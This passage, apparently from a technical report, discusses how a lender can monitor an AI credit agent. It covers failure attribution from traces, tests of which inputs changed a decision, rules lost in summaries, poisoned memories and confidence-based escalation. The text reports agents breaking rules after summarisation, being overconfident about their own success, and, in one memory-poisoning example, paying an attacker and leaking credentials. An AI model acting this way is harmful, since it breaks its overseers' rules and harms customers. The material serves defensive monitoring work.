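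Li's experiment is the closest to what the lender needs because it used a real model change and reported both false alarms and delay. However, the model that changed was judging text, not handling cases as an agent. None of these experiments tracks an agent's daily rates through a known change in production.

The lender can run a version of that test itself. It could put the superseded identity policy back into a copy of its document store, replay a month of old applications in their original order, and count the days until an alert. Replaying the same month with the current policy would give the number of false alarms. If the superseded policy triggers no alert, the lender's charts do not cover this failure, and it needs to compare the policy versions in the decision log directly.

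## Experiments on traces and context use

When an alert or a complaint points to a bad run, someone at the lender has to find the step where it went wrong. In case A-2071, the lender can do this by comparing two policy versions, because it knows what to compare. Most failures have no such check, so a person or a model must read the trace. Experiments since 2025 have measured how well language models can find the faulty step from a trace. Fewer experiments have tested whether a document in the agent's input affected its decision, which a trace does not show by itself.

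### Naming the step that failed

Researchers call the task *failure attribution*: given the trace of a failed run, name the agent responsible and the step at which it made the decisive mistake. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, proposed the task and built a benchmark for it, Who&When. A mistake is decisive if correcting it, and letting the run continue sensibly from there, turns failure into success. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest counts:

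$$t^* = \min\{t : Z(\tau) = 1 \text{ and } Z(\tau^{(t)}) = 0\},$$

where $Z$ is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, and $\tau^{(t)}$ is run $\tau$ with step $t$ corrected. In case A-2071 the decisive step is the policy search, although the unnecessary request for a document only appears at the decision.

The benchmark has 184 failed runs on general research questions. Automatically assembled teams of agents produced 126 of them, with at most ten steps per run. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team, and have between 5 and 130 steps each. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the runs, nearly half an hour per run. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels and settled those by discussion.

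The researchers then prompted a model to find the mistake in three ways: reading the whole trace at once, going through it one step at a time until it saw a mistake, and repeatedly choosing which half contained the mistake (binary search). The results below are for GPT-4o without the correct answer to the task, which a lender investigating a complaint often doesn't have either.

| Method | Agent, short traces | Step, short traces | Agent, long traces | Step, long traces |
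|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29% | 19% | 12% | 4% |
| All at once | 51% | 14% | 53% | 4% |
| Step by step | 26% | 15% | 33% | 9% |
| Binary search | 30% | 17% | 36% | 7% |

On short traces, every method was worse than chance at identifying the step where the mistake occurred. Reading the whole trace at once worked best for identifying the agent responsible, and on long traces it came within five steps of the labelled mistake 43% of the time.

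Newer models do much better than GPT-4o but are still wrong about half the time or more. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on part of the same benchmark in October. Claude Opus 5 identified the correct step in 51% of short traces and 36% of long ones, and GPT-5.6 Terra did so in 52% and 36%. The percentages are consistent with a test set of only about 28 long traces, so the true rate for long traces could easily be anywhere from 21% to 54%.

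The study also examined the internal activations of seven small open models. For one 7-billion-parameter model, a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads these activations, found the failed step in 48% of short traces, while the best prompt found it in 14%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the model holds information that its answers do not express. That may be right, but the comparison favours the probes, because they were trained on labelled traces from the same benchmark and the prompts used none. A lender that rents its model could not use a probe, because it has no access to the activations.

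### Full traces against partial ones

Who&When records what each agent wrote but not what it received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that the missing inputs make at least 21% of its cases impossible to attribute reliably. Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs from three systems, one of them a single agent that fixes software. Each trace includes the full input to every model call, the tool results, and a description of the system. The researchers removed parts of the trace and measured the effect. In the version of the experiment reported below, a model could look up parts of the trace as needed and was given the correct answer to the task.

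| What the model could read | Correct component | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| No system description | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

This is the most useful result in this literature for anyone designing a log. The model finds the failed step about a third less often when the trace omits inputs, and nearly half as often when it contains only outputs. The lender's case shows why. If the trace contains the request for a second proof of address but not the policy text the agent received, a reader can't tell whether the search returned the wrong policy or the agent misread the right one.

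TraceElephant also comes with working copies of the systems, so a model can rerun a trace from a suspect step to check its guess. That raised step accuracy from 30% to 33%, or about seven more runs out of 220. Early mistakes were the hardest to find, which is discouraging for the lender because an agent's policy search comes early. In the Magentic-One runs, the model named the correct step 52% of the time when the mistake fell in the last third of the run, but only 8% of the time when it fell in the first third.

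### Graphs and audits of handoffs

Several newer methods turn the trace into a graph of which steps depend on which. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one called CHIEF. It splits the run into subtasks, has a model write acceptance criteria for each, and works backwards from the subtasks that fail them. It then rules out steps that only passed on an earlier error, or whose error a later step corrected. Using DeepSeek-V3.2 and without being given the correct answer, CHIEF found the failed step in 46% of short Who&When traces and 29% of long ones.

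In tests on long traces where the model had access to the correct answer, the graph alone raised step accuracy from 5% to 19% but lowered agent accuracy from 50% to 38%. The full method reached 29% step accuracy and 78% agent accuracy. The recent models in the October study reached similar step accuracy with plain prompts, so stronger models may no longer need some of the help the graph provides. CHIEF also retrieves worked solutions from the two collections that supplied the benchmark's questions, leaving out the question at hand. A lender would have to write its own worked solutions for credit cases.

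An agent can base a decision on a document and still use it incorrectly, so *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) checks each handoff from a source to a decision. For every step, a model identifies up to two earlier events that the step most depended on, then labels how the step used each one, for instance faithfully, by misreading it, by accepting it unverified, or by repeating an error it contained. A final pass reads the whole trace with these findings and names the decisive step.

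The researchers tested the method on 1,228 failed runs, at a total model cost of about $1.90. It named the correct step more often than the same model did when reading the whole run at once, by 2 to 11 percentage points depending on the data set. On the long Who&When traces, the gain was four runs out of 58, and simple binary search did equally well. The dependency graph alone helped inconsistently, while the audits added 2.4 to 3.4 points on all four data sets where they were tested separately.

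The gains are modest, but if the log includes both the bureau report and the decision, this kind of audit could catch the joint account error, which the lender's other checks miss.

### Disputed labels and planted failures

All these scores measure agreement with someone's label, and the labels are uncertain. In TraceElephant, agreement between annotators working independently was 0.72 on the component and 0.64 on the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. *DoVer* (2025) re-examined Who&When and found that uncertain labels were a major reason models disagreed with them. *ReCast* (2026) had three recent models label 1,496 failed runs. All three agreed on 766, and people had to settle 384.

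Part of the disagreement is about which step to count as the failure. Suppose the lender had a second agent whose job was to check policy versions, and it missed the outdated one in case A-2071. Under the rule in Who&When, the failed step is still the search, but under the rule in TraceElephant it is the missed check, because the system could have recovered until then. Both answers are reasonable, and an auditor would want to know about both mistakes. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) examined another collection, in which 81% of 143 traces contained more than one labelled error.

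The paper's main finding is that a rule that always picks the last step, without reading the run, can beat every method tested. On three of the paper's data sets of failed runs by simulated customer-service agents, this rule was right 67% to 96% of the time. Most of these agents had stopped before finishing, so the label marked where they stopped. Replay could confirm a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures, and on confirmed steps the rule's accuracy fell to near chance. On Who&When, such rules score only 12% to 16%, though the 12% on long traces still beats all three basic prompting methods with GPT-4o. The share of failures with a confirmed decisive step varies widely, reaching 87% for one GPT-4.1 agent, so the problem depends on the task and the agent.

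Planted failures, in which researchers insert an error at a known step to get reliable labels, cause the opposite distortion. On Magentic-One, which appears in both natural and planted data sets, BLADE found the decisive step in 31% of natural failures and 81% of planted ones. Length explains part of the gap, since accuracy fell to 56% on planted runs with more than seven agent steps. In 636 of 811 planted runs, the planted step was also the only one that differed from its entry in the system's progress record, so a simple comparison would have found it. Guo and colleagues removed the progress record fields before testing.

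Their audit findings also transferred poorly from planted failures to natural ones. When the audit flagged a decision for introducing an error, that decision was the decisive step in about 60% of planted cases but only 12% of natural ones. The lender should expect a rate closer to 12%.

### Context occupancy and context utilisation

*Context occupancy* is the share of the model's input limit that the current input uses. If the lender's decision step sends 24,000 tokens to a model with a limit of 200,000, occupancy is 12%. Suppliers usually return a token count with each call, so the figure is easy to log.

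Context utilisation is harder to measure, because two runs can both have 12% occupancy while one agent follows the policy and the other ignores it.

A direct way to measure utilisation is to take a document away and see whether the decision changes. Let $P(y \mid C)$ be the probability of outcome $y$ when the agent has context $C$, and let $C \setminus d$ be the same context without document $d$. A simple measure is

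$$U(d) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_y \left| P(y \mid C) - P(y \mid C \setminus d) \right|,$$

which is 0 if the document makes no difference and 1 if it changes the outcome completely. For the policy in case A-2071, the lender would do the following:

1. Restore the saved state from just before the decision, in a test environment that cannot contact the applicant.
2. Run the decision ten times with everything in place.
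3. Remove the identity policy and run it ten more times.
4. Compare how often each outcome occurs.

If the agent asks for a second proof of address in all ten runs with the policy and in two of the ten without it, $U$ is 0.8, so the policy had a large effect on that request.

Ten runs on each side is a modest number. If all ten original runs give the same result, at least five of the ten reruns must give a different one for the difference to be significant at the 5% level (two-sided Fisher's exact test). With three runs on each side, even a complete reversal would not be significant.

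The number of runs grows quickly if the lender tests more than one document. The decision in A-2071 draws on five inputs: the application form, the policy, the bureau report, the passport comparison and the sanctions result. Testing each of them takes $10 \times (5 + 1) = 60$ runs of the decision step. Doing this for all 100 of the day's cases would take 6,000 runs, while testing only the policy would take 2,000. Testing only the policy in five randomly chosen cases takes 100 runs.

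### How duplicates mislead the test

Suppose the lender's document store also holds a staff guide that repeats the rule from version 4, and the agent retrieves both.

| Removed from the input | Runs out of ten that ask for a second proof | Apparent utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | |
| Identity policy, version 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Staff guide | 10 | 0 |
| Both | 2 | 0.8 |

When two documents state the same rule, removing either one alone seems to make no difference, even though together they determine the outcome. The lender can find exact copies by comparing hashes, but it would have to search for passages that restate the rule in other words. It should then remove all the copies and restatements at once. Testing every combination of five inputs would take 32 versions of the context, or 320 runs at ten runs each.

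The agent's own notes also duplicate policy content. If the agent wrote "two proofs needed" at an earlier step, that sentence stays in the input after the policy is removed. To avoid this, the lender can restart the run from before the policy search and reuse the saved responses from the bureau and the other services.

Replacing an outdated policy with the current version is often more informative than removing it, because an agent without a policy may search again or hand the case to staff. If the agent asks for a second proof in all ten runs under the outdated version 4 and in none under the current version 5, the outdated policy caused the request, which is what the applicant and the auditor want to know.

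An agent may have used the document even if the test result is zero, because the policy may only confirm what the agent would have done anyway. The test is most informative on cases where the policy should change the outcome.

### Cheaper proxies

Because reruns cost money, a lender may prefer something it can calculate from the log.

| Proxy | Likely result in case A-2071 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
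| Citation: the decision names the document | Names version 4 | An agent can cite a document that made no difference |
| Overlap: the stated reason shares words with the document | High for version 4, and nearly as high for version 5 | Similar documents score alike; a decisive "no match" hardly scores at all |
| Audit: a model judges how the decision used its source | Probably faithful use of version 4 | It is a judgement, and it misses a bad source unless the log shows the current version |
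| Statistical dependence between messages | Nothing, because the run is too short | It needs long records |

Citations are worth requiring because they take little effort to produce and a program can check that the cited document exists and was in the input. A missing citation is a reason to look at the case, but a correct one is weak evidence that the agent used the document, for the same reason that its written reasoning is weak evidence. Text overlap between the output and the document is even weaker evidence for policies, since two versions may differ by a single number.

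Hafez and colleagues worked out the statistical approach in some detail. Their measure asks how much of the uncertainty about the next message $S'$ disappears once we know the message just sent, $A$, given the earlier state $S$:

$$\varepsilon_A = \frac{I(A; S' \mid S)}{H(S' \mid S)},$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty and $I$ is the part of it that $A$ resolves. When they replaced each message with one from another turn, the measure fell by a median of 87% to 92%, so it does respond to whether messages belong together. But on the model's side it gave a usable reading in only 25 of 58 conversations between people and AI, and short conversations were often inconclusive. It also measures association rather than cause. A ten-step credit run would be far too short for it.

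### Long inputs and the position of a document

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) summarises older research in which models made less use of information in the middle of a long text than at the ends, and performed worse as inputs grew. Those experiments used models that are now several generations old.

In the newest failure-attribution results, Claude Opus 5's accuracy falls from 51% on traces averaging nine steps to 36% on traces averaging 29. Longer traces have more steps to choose from, so the accuracy of random guessing also falls, from 19% to 4%. Relative to chance, the model did better on the longer traces. The two sets of traces also come from different systems, so the comparison can't show whether length itself still lowers accuracy.

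Chen ran a cleaner but small test. GLM-5.1, a Chinese open model, never broke a rule that was visible in its 5,900-token input. Today's input limits are many times larger, so the result is weak evidence of how an agent behaves near its limit. Chen also cites recent work in which agents stopped following prohibitions as conversations grew, even without summarising.

Because the evidence is mixed, the lender should test its own agent. It could take its longest real case and run the decision ten times with the identity policy at the beginning of the input, ten with it in the middle and ten with it at the end. Thirty runs would reveal a large effect of position, and the lender can repeat them whenever it changes the model.

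### Rules lost in summaries

When a long-running agent nears its input limit, its software replaces older messages with a short summary, a process engineers call *compaction*. The summary usually preserves the state of the task but may leave out a rule the agent received at the start.

Chen measured how often this leads to a violation. In each test, an agent received a rule, such as not emailing anyone outside the company, then a long stretch of ordinary work, then a request that broke the rule. A program checked the agent's final tool call for the forbidden action. Each model had three attempts at each of nine rules, so every figure for a single model in the table is based on 27 attempts.

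| Model | Rule visible | After a summary | Rule never given |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0% | 59% | 37% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0% | 59% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0% | 41% | 56% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0% | 30% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 4% | 63% |
| GLM-5.1 | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| All seven | 0% | 30% | 47% |

The loss of the rule explains the violations well. Three model judges assessed 81 of the summaries. No agent broke the rule in the 18 cases where the summary kept it, but agents broke it 40% of the time when the summary had dropped it. Chen also edited summaries by hand for GLM-5.1, the model with the perfect score. It committed violations 60% of the time without the rule and none once the rule was restored. When given summaries that DeepSeek had written, GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 53% of attempts. Its perfect score therefore came from writing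 better summaries, and a lender that uses a cheap model for summarising takes on that model's weakness.

Summarising puts rules specific to one organisation most at risk. It raised violations by 50 percentage points for requirements such as a spending limit or an approved region, compared with 6 points for rules that models tend to follow without being told, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. A lender's identity policy is specific to the organisation, because no model would ask for the right number of proofs of address without being told.

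The effect also depends on where the rule appears. Violations did not increase when the rule was in the system message, which the software kept out of the summary. They rose by 50 points when it was in user instructions, 45 when it was in stored memory, and 33 when it was in tool output. The lender's agent gets its policy from a search tool, so the policy is exposed. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Ghost in the Context*, found the same pattern when replaying agents' traces with limited context space. Policies in a protected position survived throughout, while those alongside the task could disappear or lose force.

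Repeated summaries are worse. The violation rate Chen measured rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds of summarization. *The Compaction Cliff* (Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer, 2026) found that the first round lost nearly half of an agent's safety rules and only 10% survived five rounds. If every round lost half of what remained, about 3% would survive, so some rules seem more durable than others.

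Chen deliberately used tight summaries, and their length makes a large difference. With a 300-word limit, 88% of rules survived and agents broke them in 7% of attempts. With a 15-word limit, 23% survived and the violation rate was 28%. The hypothetical lender's ten-step runs may never need a summary, but an agent that handles a whole day's cases in one session, or follows a patient's prescriptions for months, almost certainly will.

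The remedy is for the software to keep the rules in a separate store and put them back, word for word, after every summary. In Chen's tests of ordinary summarising, this brought violations back to 0% and added only about 47 tokens each time, and agents still completed 99% of permitted actions. If the lender's store still holds version 4 of the policy, the software will restore the wrong rule, so it should fetch the current text each time.

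### Stored memories

Some agents also keep notes from one run to the next, for example that applicants from a certain employer never need a second proof of address. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, tested how individual notes change later actions, using a method similar to the removal test. The agent retrieves four notes before an action, and the researchers save its state at that point. A language model then removes any suspected harmful instruction from one note but keeps the harmless facts. The researchers run the agent to the end with the original note and again with the edited one. They record whether the next action changed, whether an attack or a policy violation disappeared, and whether a failed task now succeeded.

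They repeat each comparison three times and take the majority result. If random variation makes a single comparison show a false change 20% of the time, taking the majority of three only lowers that rate to about 10%. The method also takes a lot of computation. With four memories and three repetitions, each action needs about 15 continuations of the run, so a ten-step run in which the agent consults its memory at every step needs about 150.

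Pan and colleagues therefore used the replays to train a small model that predicts a memory's effect without any rerun. On their hardest benchmark, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, about 4% of the retrieved memories were harmful. When set to flag 10% of harmless memories, the small model caught 55% of the harmful ones, compared with 40% for Claude Opus 5 with examples in its prompt. Even so, only about one in five of the small model's flags would be correct. These benchmarks contain deliberately poisoned memories, and a lender's outdated notes may be easier or harder to spot.

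The study also gives a reason not to treat a memory's retrieval score as a sign of its influence. In its airline example, a memory with a high relevance score was harmless, while an ordinary-looking one directed the agent to an attacker's payment address, and the agent leaked the user's credentials. The stage of the run also matters. When the small model could not see what the agent had done so far, its average precision on one benchmark fell from 0.61 to 0.47. The lender should log each memory the agent retrieves, along with its version and the step at which it was retrieved, so that suspect memories can be replayed.

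### What to log and when to alert

The lender should log each model call's input as well as its output. The log can refer to stored documents instead of copying them, as long as it also records the order and position of each item so that software can rebuild the exact input. Saving the state just before each decision lets the lender run the removal and swap tests months later.

The log should record each summarisation as a separate event, including the model that wrote the summary, hashes of the text before and after, and the rules still present. If a required rule is missing from the input when the agent makes a decision, the lender should get an alert immediately and hold the case. This check compares exact text, so it doesn't need a baseline or judgement by a model.

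Occupancy is worth logging because it predicts when the next summary will come, but a high value alone is no reason for an alert.

A regular test on fixed cases is a better way to monitor utilisation than an alert on live ones. The lender could keep 20 old applications for which versions 4 and 5 of the policy should lead to different requests, and run each one five times under each version every week, for a total of 200 runs. If switching versions normally changes the result in 19 of the 20 applications but now does so in only 14, the agent has probably begun to rely on something other than its policy. As with any other rate, the alert threshold should be based on several weeks when the agent was working properly.

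A model's opinion about which step failed, which handoff was faulty or which memory was harmful should only determine the order in which people review cases. Naagarajan and Streif built a detector of failed runs from models' internal activations and set it to flag 10% of good runs. If 5% of runs fail, a quarter of its alerts are correct. For the lender's 100 daily cases, it would raise about 13 alerts, three of them for real failures, and miss about two failures.

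## Experiments on confidence and escalation

In case A-2071, the agent gave its decision a confidence of 0.93. The lender escalated only decisions scored below 0.80, so nobody reviewed the case, and the applicant was asked for a document that the current policy doesn't require. A threshold like this protects applicants only if wrong decisions tend to have low scores. In most of the experiments below, agents' own scores were poor at distinguishing correct decisions from incorrect ones.

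### Four sources of a confidence score

A language model assigns a probability to every token it writes, and the probabilities of the tokens in a decision can serve as its confidence score. They measure how likely the model was to produce that exact wording, not how likely the content is to be right. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Paris" and "It's Paris", which are the same answer but have different token probabilities.

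The lender can also prompt the model for a numerical confidence score, repeat a step several times and count how often the results agree, or use a separate model to check the proposed action.

| Source | Available through a provider's interface? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Rarely, with the newest models | Depend on wording as well as content |
| The model's own statement | Yes | Usually too high |
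| Agreement between repeats | Yes, for the price of the extra calls | A model can repeat the same mistake |
| Separate checker | Yes, because the firm can run the checker itself | Misses steps that the agent left out |

Providers have been withdrawing token probabilities. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Google stopped returning them with Gemini 3.0 Pro and that Anthropic has never returned them for Claude. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers not to request them when reasoning is on, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol cannot run with reasoning off. Some other models in the family can, but the lender would have to give up reasoning to get the score. OpenAI's earlier *Using GPT-5.2* contains the same restriction.

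Repeating steps to measure agreement takes a lot of computation in long runs. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the computation grows with both the number of repeats and the number of steps, so running each of the ten steps in A-2071 five times means 50 steps. Agreement may also be a poor guide to whether a call is right. Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026), in *Proxy Confidence*, found that two models from a widely used closed family produced the identical tool call in 94% to 96% of repeats. For these models, agreement had an AUC of only 0.57 to 0.62 (the chance that a right call scores above a wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing). Agreement worked well for two open models whose calls varied more, with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.81.

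Their alternative is to have a small open model, the checker, read the agent's input and proposed call. The score comes from the checker's token probabilities, which the firm can see because it runs the checker itself. For the closed family, this raised the AUC to between 0.72 and 0.77. On 139 solutions to hard coding problems, a larger checker reached 0.825, compared with 0.598 for the agent's stated confidence. Across five easier data sets, the checker's average advantage was only about 0.02, so most of the benefit is in particular kinds of task.

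The method failed on a customer-service benchmark where most errors were omissions, because a checker that scores calls cannot score a missing one. At the lender, it would not detect a skipped sanctions screening, which ordinary software with a list of required steps would catch.

### Calibration error

*Calibration* is agreement between scores and the observed frequency of being right. If an agent is calibrated, 90% of the runs it scores at 0.9 are right. The usual measure of the gap is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. It sorts $n$ runs into $M$ bands by score and takes a weighted average of the gaps:

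$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\left|\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\right|,$$

where $n_m$ is the number of runs in band $m$, $\mathrm{acc}_m$ the share of them that are right, and $\mathrm{conf}_m$ their average score. Suppose the lender checks 1,000 runs, about ten days' work, and finds 50 wrong.

| Score | Runs | Wrong | Average score | Share right | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
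| Below 0.80 | 200 | 40 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.020 |
| 0.80 to 0.95 | 300 | 6 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.024 |
| Above 0.95 | 500 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.992 | 0.006 |

The ECE is 0.05, and this agent is underconfident. A different agent that gave every run a score of 0.95 would have an ECE of zero, because 95% of runs are right, but its scores would be useless for choosing which cases to review. The first agent's scores are less well calibrated but much more useful, with an AUC of about 0.83. A lender needs to measure both ECE and AUC. It should also keep the same bands from month to month because, as Lin and colleagues note, the choice of bands affects the ECE and can change which method looks best.

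### Why step scores do not add up to a run score

When an agent produces a score at every step, averaging the scores hides a single bad step. If nine steps score 0.99 and the policy search scores 0.30, the average is 0.92, but the run has at most a 30% chance of being right if everything depends on that search.

Multiplying works only if errors are independent, and Lin and colleagues show with a coin that calibrated step scores don't solve this. Suppose an agent's two steps both succeed when a coin lands heads and both fail on tails. A score of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated for each step, and the product is 0.25, but the run succeeds half the time. If instead one step succeeds on heads and the other on tails, the scores and their product are the same and the run never succeeds. For two steps with success probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ and correlation $\rho$,

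$$P(\text{both right}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2, \qquad \sigma_i^2 = p_i(1-p_i),$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of step $i$'s outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). The step scores do not contain $\rho$. Beyond two steps, even knowing every pairwise correlation is not enough. The product also treats every error as final, although agents sometimes repair their mistakes.

*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) compares three simple ways to turn a baseline agent's step scores into a confidence score for the whole run. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.31 using the last step's score, 0.29 using the average and 0.26 using the lowest. Even an error of 0.26 is far too large for a lender to rely on the score. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) instead learns a run score from the token probabilities of whole runs with known outcomes. This approach is sounder,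 but many providers no longer supply the token probabilities it needs.

### How well agents predict their own success

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult software tasks. A second copy of each model estimated the chance of success before the attempt, partway through, or after seeing the finished code. In one version, the second copy was prompted to look for bugs first.

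| Model | Actual success | Average estimate afterwards | AUC before | AUC afterwards | AUC after a bug search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three were badly overconfident. Estimates made after seeing the finished work seemed slightly worse at separating success from failure, perhaps because plausible code is reassuring, but with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. Claude's confidence fell partway through in 97% of runs, and by about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed, so an alert on falling confidence would have been nearly useless for detecting failures.

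The bug search reduced the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. For GPT, it lowered all the estimates by a similar amount. A standard statistical rescaling of the original estimates reduced GPT's ECE much further, to 0.01. A lender with enough checked cases can use rescaling to correct scores that are too high, but rescaling cannot change their order, so it does not help when scores fail to separate correct results from incorrect ones.

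These models are now about a year old, and the tasks were hard enough that most attempts failed, which leaves more room for overconfidence than a lender's routine cases do. But 2025 experiments by Barkan and colleagues, cited by Kaddour and colleagues, also found every tested model overconfident on coding tasks. Lin and colleagues tested four models on runs of up to 50 steps, and the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all steps also hid overconfidence that appeared late in the runs.

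Training can improve an agent's confidence estimates. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, for stating a probability at each step that matched the eventual outcome. In simulated household tasks, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 without lowering the success rate. In a separate experiment on recorded runs in three environments, the AUC rose from roughly chance to between 0.68 and 0.85.

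But a formula that used only the step number and the length of the output matched or beat the trained score in two of the three environments. Long runs fail more often, so a score can look good just by tracking length. After Hathidara removed those effects, the trained scores still had AUCs of 0.63 to 0.81. The agent had mostly learned which tasks it would fail, and was much less able to distinguish a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. For the lender, a score like that would flag thin credit files but probably miss A-2071, an easy case that went wrong because of an outdated document.

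Simpler methods may be enough for single judgements. Hsiao warned models that they had been overconfident in the past and asked them to argue both sides before scoring a text. Together, these prompt changes cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's calibration error from 8.9% to 3.8%. For newer GPT models, stated confidence was more reliable than token probabilities on subjective judgements. The lender could try the same prompt at its decision step, though an agent's decision also depends on earlier steps in the run.

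### When the scores shift

If the agent's average score falls from 0.90 to 0.85, rerunning the fixed test applications shows whether the applicants or the agent changed, as it does for the escalation rate. If applications have become harder, each score band is still about as accurate as before. If a new model simply gives lower scores, the lender's limit of 0.80 sends more cases to staff even though the risk has not changed.

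The third possibility is that the scores no longer match the outcomes. For example, the share of right decisions in the middle band might fall from 98% to 90%. Only reviewers' verdicts can show this. In a random sample of 100 runs from that band, the lender would expect about ten wrong decisions instead of two. Calibration can get worse while the distribution of scores stays the same, which leaves a drift chart of the scores flat. For example, the agent may be just as confident as before when the store serves an outdated policy.

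Xie argues that when monitoring detects such a change, a firm may have to suspend its old calibration guarantees and rebuild them. The lender should keep a separate calibration table for each combination of model and prompt, and check the 0.80 limit before applying it to a new model.

### Escalation as a threshold rule

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, treat escalation as a comparison of two costs. If review costs $c_\ell$, a wrong decision costs $c_w$, and the agent is right with probability $p$, then acting has an expected cost of $(1-p)c_w$. Escalating is cheaper when

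$$p < \tau^* = 1 - \frac{c_\ell}{c_w}.$$

The lender's limit of 0.80 therefore implies that a wrong decision costs five times as much as a review. If a review costs \$10 and a wrong decision \$200, the limit should be 0.95. The table shows the consequences for the same 1,000 runs, assuming for now that reviewers correct every error they see.

| Runs sent to staff | Automated | Wrong among automated | Error rate | Needless escalations | Total cost |
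|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 0 | \$10,000 |
| 200 at random | 800 | about 40 | about 5% | about 190 | \$10,000 |
| 200 with scores below 0.80 | 800 | 10 | 1.25% | 160 | \$4,000 |
| 500 with scores up to 0.95 | 500 | 4 | 0.8% | 454 | \$5,800 |

Two rows have the same escalation rate, 20%, so the rate alone is not enough to tell them apart. In one, the agent escalates 40 of the 50 wrong runs, and 1.25% of automated decisions are wrong. In the other, it escalates cases at random, and about 5% of automated decisions are wrong, the same as with no escalation.

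In the last row, runs in the middle band are right 98% of the time, although their scores suggest 90%. Because of this miscalibration, the formula's limit of 0.95 costs \$1,800 more than a limit of 0.80. The lender should apply the formula to the observed accuracy of each band. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) similarly concludes that, for agents that pass work to a stronger model, the threshold rule succeeds only if the agent's running estimate of success is calibrated.

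These scores are also better than the ones Kaddour and colleagues measured. The highest AUC in their table is 0.64. At that AUC, if the scores of right and wrong runs are normally distributed with equal variance, escalating the 200 lowest-scoring runs would catch only about 18 of the 50 wrong ones, and about 4% of automated decisions would be wrong.

So the lender needs two other measures alongside the escalation rate. The first is the share of automated runs that are wrong, which the lender can estimate only by having staff review a random sample. In a sample of 200 automated runs, it would expect two or three errors if the error rate were 1.25% and ten if it were 5%. If 300 sampled runs contain no errors, the true rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. This measure is slow, because staff reviewing five runs a day would take 60 working days to review 300.

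The second is the share of escalations that were needless because the agent's decision was right. Some are unavoidable, since a policy may require a person to approve certain cases whatever the score.

Lin and colleagues distinguish the risk of failure from the benefit of intervening. Two runs may be equally likely to be wrong, but the lender can withdraw an unnecessary document request more easily than it can recover a loan it has paid out. It should therefore set a separate limit for each kind of action.

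### Whether agents escalate at the right moments

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on recorded human decisions, including 20,000 loan applications. Each prompt gave the accuracy of a simple rule for that kind of case. The model made a prediction, then chose whether to act or escalate. The researchers estimated the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time.

This implicit threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. For two sizes of Qwen3.5, it was 56% and 81%. A lender that switches to another model in the same family could therefore see its escalation rate change sharply, even with the same applicants and prompt. GPT-5-mini's estimate of its own accuracy was nearly right overall (80%, against an actual 78%), but in individual groups of cases it was up to 38 points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high on toxic comments.

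Telling the models that a wrong decision cost four times as much as a review helped most when they also reasoned at length. GPT-5-mini then made the cheaper choice 87% of the time, up from 65%, and the smaller Qwen model did so 79% of the time, up from 62%. The tasks were simple yes-or-no predictions with the accuracy supplied, so an agent that must judge its own accuracy would probably do worse.

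An agent may also never detect that something is missing. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) added three to five gaps, such as an undefined term or two conflicting instructions, to each of 300 database and software tasks. The agent could ask a simulated colleague questions, but the colleague answered only those that targeted a real gap. An agent passes a task if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

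| Model | Database tasks, full information | Database tasks, must ask | Gaps asked about | Software tasks, full information | Software tasks, must ask | Gaps asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 67% | 2% | 24% |
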